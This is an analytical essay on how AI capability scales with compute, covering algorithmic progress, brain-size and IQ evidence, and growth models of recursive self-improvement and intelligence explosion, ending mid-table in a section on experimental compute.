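Holding algorithms fixed may also miss part of what compute contributes, since researchers need compute to test new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this experimental compute is the main limit on algorithmic progress. In their model, slower growth in compute slows horizon growth through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they forecast a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 under simple extrapolation. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption about experiments, which the Llama and Qwen data don't test.

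*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports another way that algorithmic progress depends on compute. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without individual improvements from this period. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the tested changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings.

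Most of the missing progress seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the other was the better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from their small models to the training runs of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, with these two changes accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long, and a small error in the exponents would change the total considerably.

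If they are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the starting point. A laboratory that trained the same kind of transformer every year with ever more compute would seem to make its algorithms 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but would show no improvement compared with the previous year's transformer. Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress would then come from added compute, so subtracting the usual estimates of algorithmic progress would give too low an exponent for compute.

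A much larger set of models gives some support to the view that compute matters more than the passage of time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examines about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and estimates the best score a developer could expect on each of six benchmarks with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of the six, a curve fitted to earlier models also described later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, however, the attainable score kept rising at the same compute. This exception is important because mathematics is one of the areas where reinforcement learning and longer thinking have helped most.

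### Altman's logarithm and the value of AI

In *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepts that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But he draws the opposite conclusion from Thorstad's. He claims that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and so sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

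Epoch AI's index fits the first claim well, since it rises by about the same number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. The second claim is much stronger than necessary for his argument. If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, it would follow a power law in resources, because an exponential undoes a logarithm. With an exponent above one, each doubling of resources would more than double the value, so the return on investment would keep rising. With an exponent below one, value would grow more slowly than resources, and further investment would eventually stop being worthwhile. "Super-exponential" growth would mean that value eventually outgrows every power law.

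Revenue gives a rough test. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose about 3.3-fold, from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. The cost of the largest training runs grew at a similar rate, about 3.5-fold a year, but their compute grew faster. This looks like an ordinary power law, with revenue growing as compute raised to the power of about 0.75. In September 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If so, growth has accelerated, as Altman's claim would predict, but it would also accelerate if more companies had started to buy an existing product.

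The time horizon leads to a similar answer if a task is worth the wages a person would earn doing it. A task twice as long is then worth twice as much, and the value of the longest task a model can do grew 3.4-fold a year until 2025, about as fast as the cost of training. This probably undervalues long tasks, because a system that can work alone for a week may do the whole job, while one that needs a person to check its work every ten minutes saves some of that person's time.

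Falling prices complicate the comparison. Altman writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of the price of reaching fixed benchmark scores. One found that the price has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year since 2023, and the other found an average factor of 13 a year. If revenue triples while the price of the same work falls tenfold, customers are buying about 30 times as much of it. The value to them has grown by less than that, because much of the extra work was not worth buying at the old price. But the value may have grown faster than revenue, because customers also pay less for the work they already valued highly.

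Fogelson and colleagues call revenue "a singularly important metric", because companies can keep multiplying their compute only while revenue keeps up. They also show why value may stop rising with capability. They imagine one software engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours and cares only how often it is correct, and another who wants to delegate the longest possible project. Once accuracy is close to 100%, a better model is worth little to the first engineer, but the second keeps benefiting as models become able to complete longer projects. Similarly, a cheap smartphone can already beat the world chess champion, so most players would pay nothing for a stronger program.

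Competition can have the opposite effect. If a contract goes to whichever company has the best model, a tiny lead in capability can win all the revenue. A company's income can then grow much faster than the value of its technology to society, because some of that income comes from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival for a model almost as good.

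## Brains and human differences as evidence

A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have built telescopes, vaccines and factories. If such a modest increase in brain size made that difference, the returns to computing power could be much larger than chess ratings and weather forecasts suggest.

### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) develops this argument in detail against the view that equal gains in intelligence always take exponentially more hardware. Brains grew about fourfold, not a hundredfold, between *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor of humans, and modern humans. He concludes that better intelligence "has not required exponential increases in computing power".

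He thinks most of the gap comes from better algorithms, meaning the way the brain processes information, rather than from brain size. The size of an organ can evolve quickly, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner.

Brain size matters to his argument because brains use a lot of energy, about 20% of the body's total in humans. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, or extra neurons added little thinking, natural selection would favour saving the energy, and brains would shrink. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so larger brains must have remained worth the energy they used as the brain's algorithms improved.

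Yudkowsky also argues from the timing of human evolution. By his rough dates, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took only 1.8 million more to evolve into modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second step should have taken longer. He thinks stronger selection for intelligence could have hidden only some of the added difficulty. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, while one that raises it by 0.03% has about a 0.06% chance. If the benefit of each improvement had shrunk that much, the evolution of intelligence would nearly have stopped.

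But fitness isn't the same as intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges that small mental advantages could have brought outsized rewards, for example if everyone wanted the cleverest mate. Brains could then have kept growing even though each increase in size added less ability than the last.

A fourfold increase is also only two doublings, and we can't determine from fossils how much intelligence each one added. The argument therefore counts only against logarithmic relations in which each doubling adds almost no intelligence. And if most of the gain in intelligence came from better algorithms, the brain's effective compute rose by an unknown factor. If the algorithms became 100 times more efficient, for example, effective compute rose 400-fold.

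Yudkowsky calls it "entirely pointless" to predict when AI will arrive by extrapolating Moore's law, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do. He doesn't use brains to argue that faster computers will lead to smarter machines.

### Language and accumulated knowledge

Science is the work of many human brains. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can use language to build on what others learned centuries ago, so a Moon landing is a poor measure of what one brain can do. If language was a threshold that our ancestors crossed only once, making a machine's "brain" four times larger might not produce a comparable leap.

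Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously but replies that humans may be only slightly past the threshold, since people can't copy a skill from one mind to another the way computers copy programs. The printing press brought large gains long after people had learned to speak and write. He doubts that we have passed every important threshold.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks human intelligence is close to the maximum. But it doesn't justify the inference from brain size, because the printing press greatly increased what people could achieve without enlarging their brains.

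The contributions of brains and culture to human ability may be impossible to separate. Yudkowsky imagines giving chimpanzees a device that transfers skills directly between their brains, and expects that they still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. A human who grew up without language or teachers wouldn't understand it either. Each contribution depends on the other, as with faster computers and better models in weather forecasting.

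### Elephants, whales and neuron counts

Species with larger brains handle complex information better on average, according to *Aging*, an article about elephants. But although elephants' brains are three times the size of ours, *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that elephants are less able than chimpanzees to use tools or recognise themselves in a mirror.

Neuron counts may explain this. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, compared with an average of 86 billion in humans. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer most closely associated with reasoning, had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the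 human number.

The result fits the view that cortical neurons matter most, but it also shows how researchers can adjust a measure to fit the facts. Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that intelligence depends on the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, which would put the elephant far ahead of humans. After the count, she and her colleagues favoured the cortex alone.

Whales provide a further test, but researchers disagree about how many cortical neurons they have. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, counted neurons in small samples from the brains of ten pilot whales and estimated that the whole cortex contains 37.2 billion, almost twice the human number. They concluded that neuron numbers don't explain human superiority.

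For *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues broke down half of a whale's brain into a suspension of cell nuclei, mixed it evenly and counted the nuclei in small portions. They found a quarter as many cortical neurons as earlier researchers had found in the species using a different method, and suspect that those researchers took too few samples.

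| Animal | Brain mass | Cortical neurons, from mixed suspensions | Cortical neurons, from tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion | 21 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion | – |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
| Pilot whale | 3.6 kg | about 3 billion (predicted) | 37.2 billion |

The prediction for pilot whales is based on related land animals, such as pigs and antelopes. It is a twelfth of the older count, and differences between individual whales can't explain a gap that large. The minke whale result makes the lower figure more believable, although that result comes from a single animal.

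Even if the newer counts are right, they don't show that the number of neurons alone accounts for human abilities. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues estimate that the human cortex has twice as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the number also varies by 100% or more between people. Some of that variation is surely measurement error, but if the figure is even roughly right, two people can differ in cortical neurons by as much as an average person differs from a gorilla, even though the two people's abilities are far more alike.

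### Brain size and IQ

Comparing people with one another avoids some of these problems, because all human brains have broadly the same design. Early brain-scan research suggested a strong correlation (0.51) between brain size and intelligence, but most later studies found weaker ones. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. It also repeated the analysis with many different choices of studies and methods. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters of the reasonable estimates were no higher than 0.26.

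Some researchers prefer a higher figure. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes a reanalysis that found a correlation of 0.31 among healthy adults, and 0.39 in the studies with the best intelligence tests. The correlation was 0.28 in a single sample of 18,426 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in brain volume account for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Knowing a person's brain volume reduces the typical error in guessing their IQ from 15 points to 14.6. Even a correlation of 0.4 would reduce it only to 13.7.

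More detailed measurements of the cortex haven't improved predictions of intelligence much. In *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, total cortical surface area accounts for 2.7% of the variation in intelligence. Lewis, Imani and Tohka (2024) found in *Intelligence and cortical morphometry* that adding cortical thickness to brain volume didn't reliably improve predictions of IQ.

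Some of the correlation may come from causes other than size. Yudkowsky mentions childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites, either of which could affect both brain growth and test scores. Men also have larger brains than women on average, but there is little or no difference in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain compensate for the difference in size.

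A weak correlation between brain size and IQ doesn't prove that a much larger brain would bring little benefit. Adult brains don't differ enormously in size, so other differences can account for most of the variation in IQ even if size has a substantial effect. Suppose brain volume has a standard deviation of a tenth of the average. A correlation of 0.24 then means a 10% larger brain goes with 3.6 more IQ points. If each additional 10% of the average volume kept adding 3.6 points, a brain ten times the normal size would add 324 points. If the relation were logarithmic, it would add 87. For a brain 30% larger than average, the two predictions differ by only about one point, so we can hardly tell from human data which is right.

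The same calculation suggests that brain size explains little of the gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees. For a person with a brain a third of the normal size, about as big as a chimpanzee's, it predicts an IQ of about 76 if the relation is linear and 58 if it is logarithmic. Most people with IQs in that range can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do. The extrapolation is crude, but it supports Yudkowsky's view that the brain's algorithms matter more than its size.

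### Converting compute into IQ points

People with different IQs don't differ much in brain size, but their differences in ability can still be compared with what AI systems gain from extra compute. One rough estimate is that each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

The estimate compares how much more compute AI systems need, and how much higher an IQ people need, to go from usually failing a test item to usually passing it. AI systems typically take about a year to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark, and effective compute grows roughly tenfold in that time. On IQ tests based on item response theory, the chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If the two changes represent the same gain in ability, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points.

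At that rate, an AI would need 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from an IQ of 100 to 1,000. It would need 36 at 25 points per order of magnitude, or 9 at 100 points. If model size and training data grew in the usual balance, an increase of 18 orders of magnitude would also require about a billion times as much data. Perhaps five of the 18 could come from better processors before they reached a physical limit on energy use, and another five from better algorithms. The remaining eight would have to come from building more hardware.

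The weakest step is treating the two changes as equal. People with the same IQ know different things and make different mistakes, so the probability of a correct answer rises more gradually with IQ. AI models often learn from similar text, so they may differ from one another less, or in other ways. The estimate also compares single IQ questions with whole benchmarks. Scores on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions take longer to rise from 10% to 90% than the probability of answering any one question correctly, which would make the estimate of 50 points too low.

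Two other estimates suggest that 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute is too high. By Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, effective compute grows about 50-fold a year, not tenfold, which would lower the figure to about 30 points. The second estimate uses models trained with similar methods. Going from 10% to 90% on the FrontierMath benchmark would take about 14 points on Epoch AI's index, if the benchmark's curve keeps the slope it has between two versions of GPT-5. The Llama models gained nine points on the index for each tenfold increase in compute, so 14 points would take about 1.6 orders of magnitude, which also works out to about 30 IQ points per tenfold increase.

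Direct testing gives a still lower number. TrackingAI, a project that gives IQ tests to AI models, recorded a rise in scores from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026 on questions kept offline, which models were less likely to have seen in training. That is 15 to 20 points a year, or 15 to 20 points per tenfold increase in effective compute if compute grows tenfold annually.

Defenders of the higher estimate regard this as a lower bound because AI skills are uneven. A model may solve some hard questions while failing easy ones, so its total score rises more slowly than its best abilities. But this unevenness also makes a single IQ score misleading. A person who scores 125 can usually do many things the test doesn't cover, such as learning a new job over several months, and we can't assume the same of a model with that score.

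Another objection is that we can infer little about intelligence from the shape of the benchmark curves. Researchers rarely publish a test that AI systems already pass, they try to make new tests hard enough to last, and no score can exceed 100%, so we would expect S-shaped curves however fast AI was improving. A defender can answer that the curves are symmetrical when plotted against the logarithm of compute but lopsided when plotted against compute itself. That makes the logarithm a convenient scale, but it doesn't show that compute caused the improvement, because the curves, like the historical records, look much the same when plotted against the date.

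An IQ of 1,000 is also far beyond any human rank, and good data on human scores end at around 145. To extend the scale, researchers would need questions that an AI with an IQ of 500 usually fails and one with an IQ of 550 usually answers, but they would need such AIs to identify those questions. Until then, the 18 orders of magnitude are an extrapolation along a straight line rather than an estimate of the computing power needed for a known ability.

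The estimate is more useful for small differences near the human range. If a 50-point gain raises the chance of answering a question from 10% to 90%, another 50 points raise it to 99.9%. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 50 points, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, an AI could go from matching a person to leading by 100 points in two years. At 15 points a year, it would take almost seven years.

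## What slow returns to compute mean for recursive self-improvement

Most of the evidence so far concerns the gains from compute that people supply, such as the chips companies buy. In recursive self-improvement, machines do the research that raises effective compute, so the speed of progress depends on how capable the machines already are. Sublinear returns stop this process early in models where each machine makes a single contribution to its successor, but not necessarily in models where research continues at some rate.

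### The equation behind Bostrom's 18 months

Bostrom's illustrative scenario fits into one equation. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, measured so that *I* = 1 when the system contributes as much design effort as all the people working on it. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)*I*

The 1 in brackets is the people's effort, which stays constant, and the *I* beside it is the system's own effort. The last *I* is there because Bostrom assumes that a unit of intelligence takes less effort to add as the system grows. The constant *k* is ln 2 divided by 18 months, so the people alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months.

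If the system starts at *I* = 1 and *t* is in months, the solution is

*I* = 2<sup>*t*/18</sup> / (2 − 2<sup>*t*/18</sup>)

At 18 months the denominator is zero and *I* is infinite. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the next three take 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5, and *I* reaches a thousand times its starting value less than a day before the 18 months are up. These results match the figures Thorstad reports from Bostrom's book.

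The roboticist Hans Moravec published a version of Bostrom's equation on his website before the book came out. His note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It relates the world's knowledge, *W*, to the speed of its computers, *V*. Equal additions to knowledge multiply speed by the same factor, so *V* = e<sup>*W*</sup>. People add knowledge at a constant rate and computers add it in proportion to their speed, so d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*. Therefore d*V*/d*t* = (1 + *V*)*V*, which is Bostrom's equation in other units. If the unit of time is 26 months, the two equations give the same dates.

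Moravec thought the first assumption "surely too optimistic". He had in mind independent innovations whose benefits multiply, such as an algorithm that halves the computation needed and a circuit design that fits twice as many gates into the same space. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes computation.

### When growth accelerates

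Bostrom's equation leaves out the two kinds of diminishing returns that critics emphasise. Extra researchers may add less than proportionally, and improvements may get harder to find. To include both, let effective compute, *A*, grow at a percentage rate proportional to

*R*<sup>*a*</sup> / *A*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *R* is research effort. If *a* is 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by 52%. If *b* is 0.4, then each time *A* doubles, the same effort produces growth only 1/1.32 times as fast as before.

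If machines do the research and their effort is *A*<sup>*g*</sup>, the growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>*ag* − *b*</sup>. Growth is faster than exponential if *ag* is greater than *b*, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if *ag* is smaller. Each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>*b* − *ag*</sup> times as long as the one before.

The table shows one case of each kind. In all three, *a* is 0.6, *g* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

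| *b* | Change in time per doubling | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13% shorter each time | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | infinite after 7.7 years |
| 0.6 | none | 1 year | 10 years | exponential growth |
| 0.8 | 15% longer each time | 3.5 years | 20 years | growth continues but slows |

Returns diminish in both ways in every row, but growth in the first row is still explosive. Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee a slowdown, because research effort may grow faster than the difficulty of each doubling of intelligence. A critic made this point about a blog post in which Thorstad wrote that if each doubling is harder than the last, the pace of doubling will steadily slow even when self-improving AI does all the research. The critic also noted that Thorstad's paper avoids the mistake.

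A small change in the other exponents can reverse the result. If *g* is 0.5, perhaps because copies of an AI system duplicate each other's work, *ag* is 0.3 and growth slows in all three rows. The dispute over whether *g* is close to one therefore matters as much as the dispute over how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Diminishing returns that are too weak to prevent an explosion can still delay it. We can model them by dividing the right-hand side of Bostrom's equation by *I*<sup>*b*</sup>. If *b* is 0.5, intelligence becomes infinite after 41 months instead of 18. If *b* is 1, intelligence never becomes infinite, because the system's own effort only briefly speeds up growth at the start, and then the doubling time drifts back towards 18 months.

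A small change in a growth equation can turn exponential growth into a singularity. In 1999 Moravec found that d*x*/d*t* = *x* gives an exponential and d*x*/d*t* = *x*² gives a singularity, but he couldn't work out what happens for exponents between 1 and 2. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that any exponent above 1 gives a singularity, though its date moves later without limit as the exponent approaches 1. If *x* starts at 1, an exponent of 1.1 puts the singularity at *t* = 10 and an exponent of 1.01 puts it at *t* = 100.

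We can't find the border by watching growth for a while. At *t* = 10, the exponential has grown 22,000-fold and the curve with an exponent of 1.01 has grown 38,000-fold. The two differ by a factor of 1.7, and the second is only 10% of the way to the time at which it becomes infinite. Over such a range, some physical limit would probably matter more than the difference between the exponents.

### If intelligence is the logarithm of compute

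So far *A* has been effective compute. Thorstad's evidence suggests that intelligence rises only with the logarithm of effective compute, so let intelligence be *x* = log<sub>2</sub> *A*, which rises by one unit each time *A* doubles. How the two grow depends on which of them drives research.

Suppose research effort is proportional to *x*, because machines do better research only if they are more intelligent. If improvements don't get harder, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*. Intelligence then grows exponentially and compute grows double exponentially, but neither becomes infinite in finite time. Moravec considered nearly the same case in a 2003 note and called the result "vastly fast", though without a singularity. He also found that squaring the logarithmic factor restores the singularity.

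If improvements do get harder, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *kx*/*A*<sup>*b*</sup>, and difficulty eventually grows faster than research effort for any *b* above zero. Let *b* be 0.2, so each unit of intelligence makes the next one 15% harder to add. At *x* = 3, another unit raises research effort by a third, which more than offsets the added difficulty. At *x* = 10, it raises effort by only 10%, which is not enough. The number of units added per year therefore peaks at around *x* = 7. By *x* = 20 it is half what it was at *x* = 10, and by *x* = 40 it is a sixteenth of what it was at *x* = 10. The percentage growth rate falls from the start. This is the strongest version of Thorstad's objection to an explosion, because a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than even a weak power law.

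But research effort may be proportional to *A* instead, if a laboratory uses its effective compute to run more copies of its system. In Moravec's 1999 model, which has this structure, knowledge is the logarithm of computing power, but computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, and both reach infinity at the same finite time.

The logarithm still greatly changes what that singularity would be like. In the version where computers do all the work, computing power is *V* = 1/*s* and knowledge is *W* = ln(1/*s*), where *s* is the time remaining. With a thousandth of a unit of time left, computing power is 1,000 and knowledge is 6.9. With a millionth left, they are 1,000,000 and 13.8. Knowledge gains only 2.3 units each time the remaining time shrinks tenfold, so nearly all of its infinite rise comes too close to the singularity for any physical machine to reach. If energy or chips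 ran out after computing power had grown a millionfold, knowledge would have risen by 13.8 units. In this model, people working unaided would add that much in 13.8 units of time, or 30 years on Bostrom's scale.

Self-improvement could therefore accelerate despite slow returns to compute. Effective compute and the amount of research done could both explode, but slow returns make it much less likely that each machine's intelligence would explode with them.

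### The objection from economic growth

The economic reply to Thorstad concerns the amount of research done. Sevilla, commenting on Harris's summary, cited *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 report by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, as showing that hyperbolic growth can arise despite strongly diminishing returns to innovation. A Hear This Idea podcast episode about the report, *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, lists "increasing returns to scale" first among its topics.

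A small model shows how the argument works. Let output be *TK*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *T* is technology and *K* is the stock of machines, including AI systems that do the work of people. The economy spends a constant share of output on new machines and another on research, and technology grows at the rate *R*<sup>*a*</sup>/*T*<sup>*b*</sup>, as before. Growth then accelerates if

*a* > *b*(1 − *α*)

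If machines add nothing to output, *α* is zero and the condition is that *a* exceeds *b*, as for machines that only do research. If AI can replace all human labour and nothing else is scarce, *α* is 1, since twice as many machines produce twice as much. The right-hand side is then zero, and growth accelerates however hard new ideas are to find. The stock of machines would grow exponentially even with no new technology, and research would grow with it. New ideas would therefore keep coming, and each would make the stock grow a little faster.

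With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 3, diminishing returns are severe, and progress would slow quickly if machines only did research. But if *α* is 1, the growth rate rises by about 10% every time the stock of machines doubles. Land, minerals, energy and any work that people insist on doing themselves all reduce *α*, and with these values of *a* and *b*, growth stops accelerating once *α* falls below 0.83.

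Thorstad answered that he never called diminishing returns decisive in his paper, and added, "of course they aren't: just strengthen your growth assumptions proportionally". This is consistent with the paper, but he is conceding that the outcome depends on the sizes of the exponents, which the paper doesn't estimate.

He had a stronger argument when he accused Sevilla of confusing accelerating growth, where the growth rate keeps rising, with growth that is only faster. Sevilla had said that even with weaker assumptions, economies could grow up to ten times faster than today's richest ones, and cited China's growth of more than 10% a year in the 2000s. But an economy that jumps to a steady 10% a year is growing exponentially, and its growth rate is no longer rising.

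They also disagreed about the past. Sevilla called accelerating growth the norm for most of human history. Thorstad answered that the fastest growth ever sustained was exponential, so history shows at most a move from slower modes of growth to faster ones. Both might be right, and the model may help explain why. For most of history, more food meant more people and more people meant more ideas, so people were an input that output could increase, like the machines in *K*. This feedback stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. AI labour could restore it, but we can't tell from the historical record whether it will.

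Harris pointed out that Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss reasons against explosive growth, and that these would apply to an intelligence explosion too. Governments may regulate AI, developers may hold back powerful systems they can't control, and electricity, cars and computers arguably didn't accelerate growth much.

### A burst of progress without an explosion

Some of this disagreement is about how much change counts as a singularity. One commenter proposed a threshold of tenfold economic growth within a decade, or 26% a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it is far less than Thorstad's hypothesis requires.

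Kirk-Giannini and Davidson base their defence of the singularity hypothesis on a similar distinction, between a weak version and a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it and faces weaker objections. They support the strong version with evidence that strong growth assumptions are plausible in machine learning and with a mathematical model of when such growth would occur.

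The equations support the idea that progress could be alarmingly fast without accelerating. Suppose *b* is 0.8, as in the last row of the earlier table, so growth slows. Suppose also that effective compute has been doubling once a year, and AI systems then take over the research and raise the total effort a hundredfold overnight. With *a* at 0.6, progress becomes 16 times as fast. It begins to slow at once, but effective compute still rises 334-fold in the first year, which would have taken more than eight years at the old pace. It then rises 14-fold in the second year and 5.5-fold in the third.

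This example has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Thorstad could accept it without giving up his conclusion, since 334 times the effective compute is only about eight doublings, which might make the systems only moderately more intelligent if intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute. People who had planned for eight years of gradual change would still have to cope with it in one year. But the burst depends on the hundredfold jump. If AI took over the research gradually, much of the progress would be spread over the transition.

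### Research productivity in chips and software

Estimating the exponents takes data on both research effort and its results. The best-known figures, which Thorstad cites, are for semiconductors and come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Thorstad rightly treats this as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find. But over the same years transistor counts rose about three-million-fold. Since they kept growing at a steady percentage rate, the extra effort must have matched the extra difficulty. In the notation above, 18<sup>*a*</sup> equals 3,000,000<sup>*b*</sup>, so *b* is about 0.19 times *a*. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count.

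These are very good returns by the growth equation's standard. If machines had been doing the research, growth would have accelerated as long as their effort rose faster than the transistor count to the power of 0.19. Effort proportional to the square root of the count would have been enough, but an exponent of 0.05, like the one for test loss, would have been too low. Diminishing returns of the size seen for transistors would delay the explosion in Bostrom's model from 18 months to about 23.

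Thorstad's central example of declining research productivity therefore does little to support his case. But it also supports the opposite case less strongly than the arithmetic might suggest, because sustaining Moore's law took expensive equipment as well as people, and thinking machines can't replace a factory. The exponent also describes a period when transistors could still be made much smaller. Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the others believe it has already ended.

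Other fields have had worse returns on research. By Thorstad's figures, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. That is a larger fall in productivity than in semiconductors, and medicine did not improve three-million-fold in return. In farming, research spending in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

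The most relevant returns for AI are those to research on algorithms, but the data on them are much poorer. One informal estimate is that algorithms become three to four times as efficient each year, while the labour used to develop them grows 1.6-fold and the hardware fourfold. If the gains came entirely from labour, each doubling of labour would bring 2.3 to 2.9 doublings of efficiency, and automated research would accelerate easily. But extra AI researchers would add nothing if the gains came entirely from hardware.

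The same estimate includes a guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, once they had adapted. That implies an exponent of 0.4 for compute. If the exponents for compute and labour sum to 1, labour's is 0.6, and we can then work out *b* from the yearly improvement in algorithms. The table gives the results for several rates of improvement. It assumes that AI systems do all the research labour, that their number grows in proportion to the efficiency of the algorithms, and that the hardware stays fixed.

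| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Implied *b* | Time per doubling after automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.21 | 52% longer each time |
| 3-fold | 0.76 | 12% longer each time |
| 4-fold | 0.60 | roughly constant |
| 10-fold | 0.36 | 15% shorter each time |
| 50-fold | 0.21 | 23% shorter each time |

The informal estimate is almost on the border between acceleration and slowdown, and its author gives roughly even odds that software alone could sustain an explosion. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year, which would put us on the accelerating side, but its 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, which spans every row of the table. Researchers can't establish whether automated research would speed up or slow down until they know how fast algorithms are improving.

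The number of AI researchers could also grow more slowly than assumed in the table, because most estimates of algorithmic progress concern training. A method that reduces the compute needed for training doesn't necessarily let a laboratory run more copies of the finished model.

### Several feedback loops together

Even if software research alone would slow down, AI systems could before long also design better chips, which would run more AI systems. Suppose that research in each field responds to total effective compute, which is software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. The returns from the two fields then add up. If each doubling of research effort brings 0.7 doublings in software and 0.7 in chips, progress in either field alone would slow down, but together they bring 1.4 doublings of effective compute, so growth accelerates.

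*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a network of research sectors, in which progress and automation in one sector make researchers in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

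Automating even 5% of chip research could push total returns past the threshold if chip returns are high. Suppose software returns are 0.8, just short of the threshold, and chip returns are 5, as they were under Moore's law. If machines do 5% of chip research, and the work responds to their effort in that proportion, chips contribute another 0.25. The total is then 1.05, just above the threshold. This is only an illustration, not Davidson and colleagues' own calculation, and the result is sensitive to chip returns. If they have fallen to 2 now that transistors are so small, the total is 0.9 and growth slows.

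The simulation produces a date six years away, but this is not quite a forecast. The simulation starts with software research fully automated, and any uncertainty in the trends used to set its parameters also applies to the date.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for better software by itself, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgments supported only by qualitative reasons.

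This order fits the equations. Software returns seem to lie near the border, while past chip returns were far above it. Producing more chips needs no new ideas, so that loop resembles the economic model with *α* close to 1. But the loops more likely to be strong enough for an explosion are also slower. A laboratory can install a better algorithm in an afternoon, while a new chip takes years to design and manufacture, and chip production can't grow faster than companies can build factories and power plants.

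### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If automation multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, each will have less compute for experiments. The table compares three assumptions about what happens then.

| AI researchers | No compute needed | Labour exponent of 0.6 | Half of the time goes on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
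| 10 times as many | 10 times as fast | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 times as many | 100 | 16 | 1.98 |
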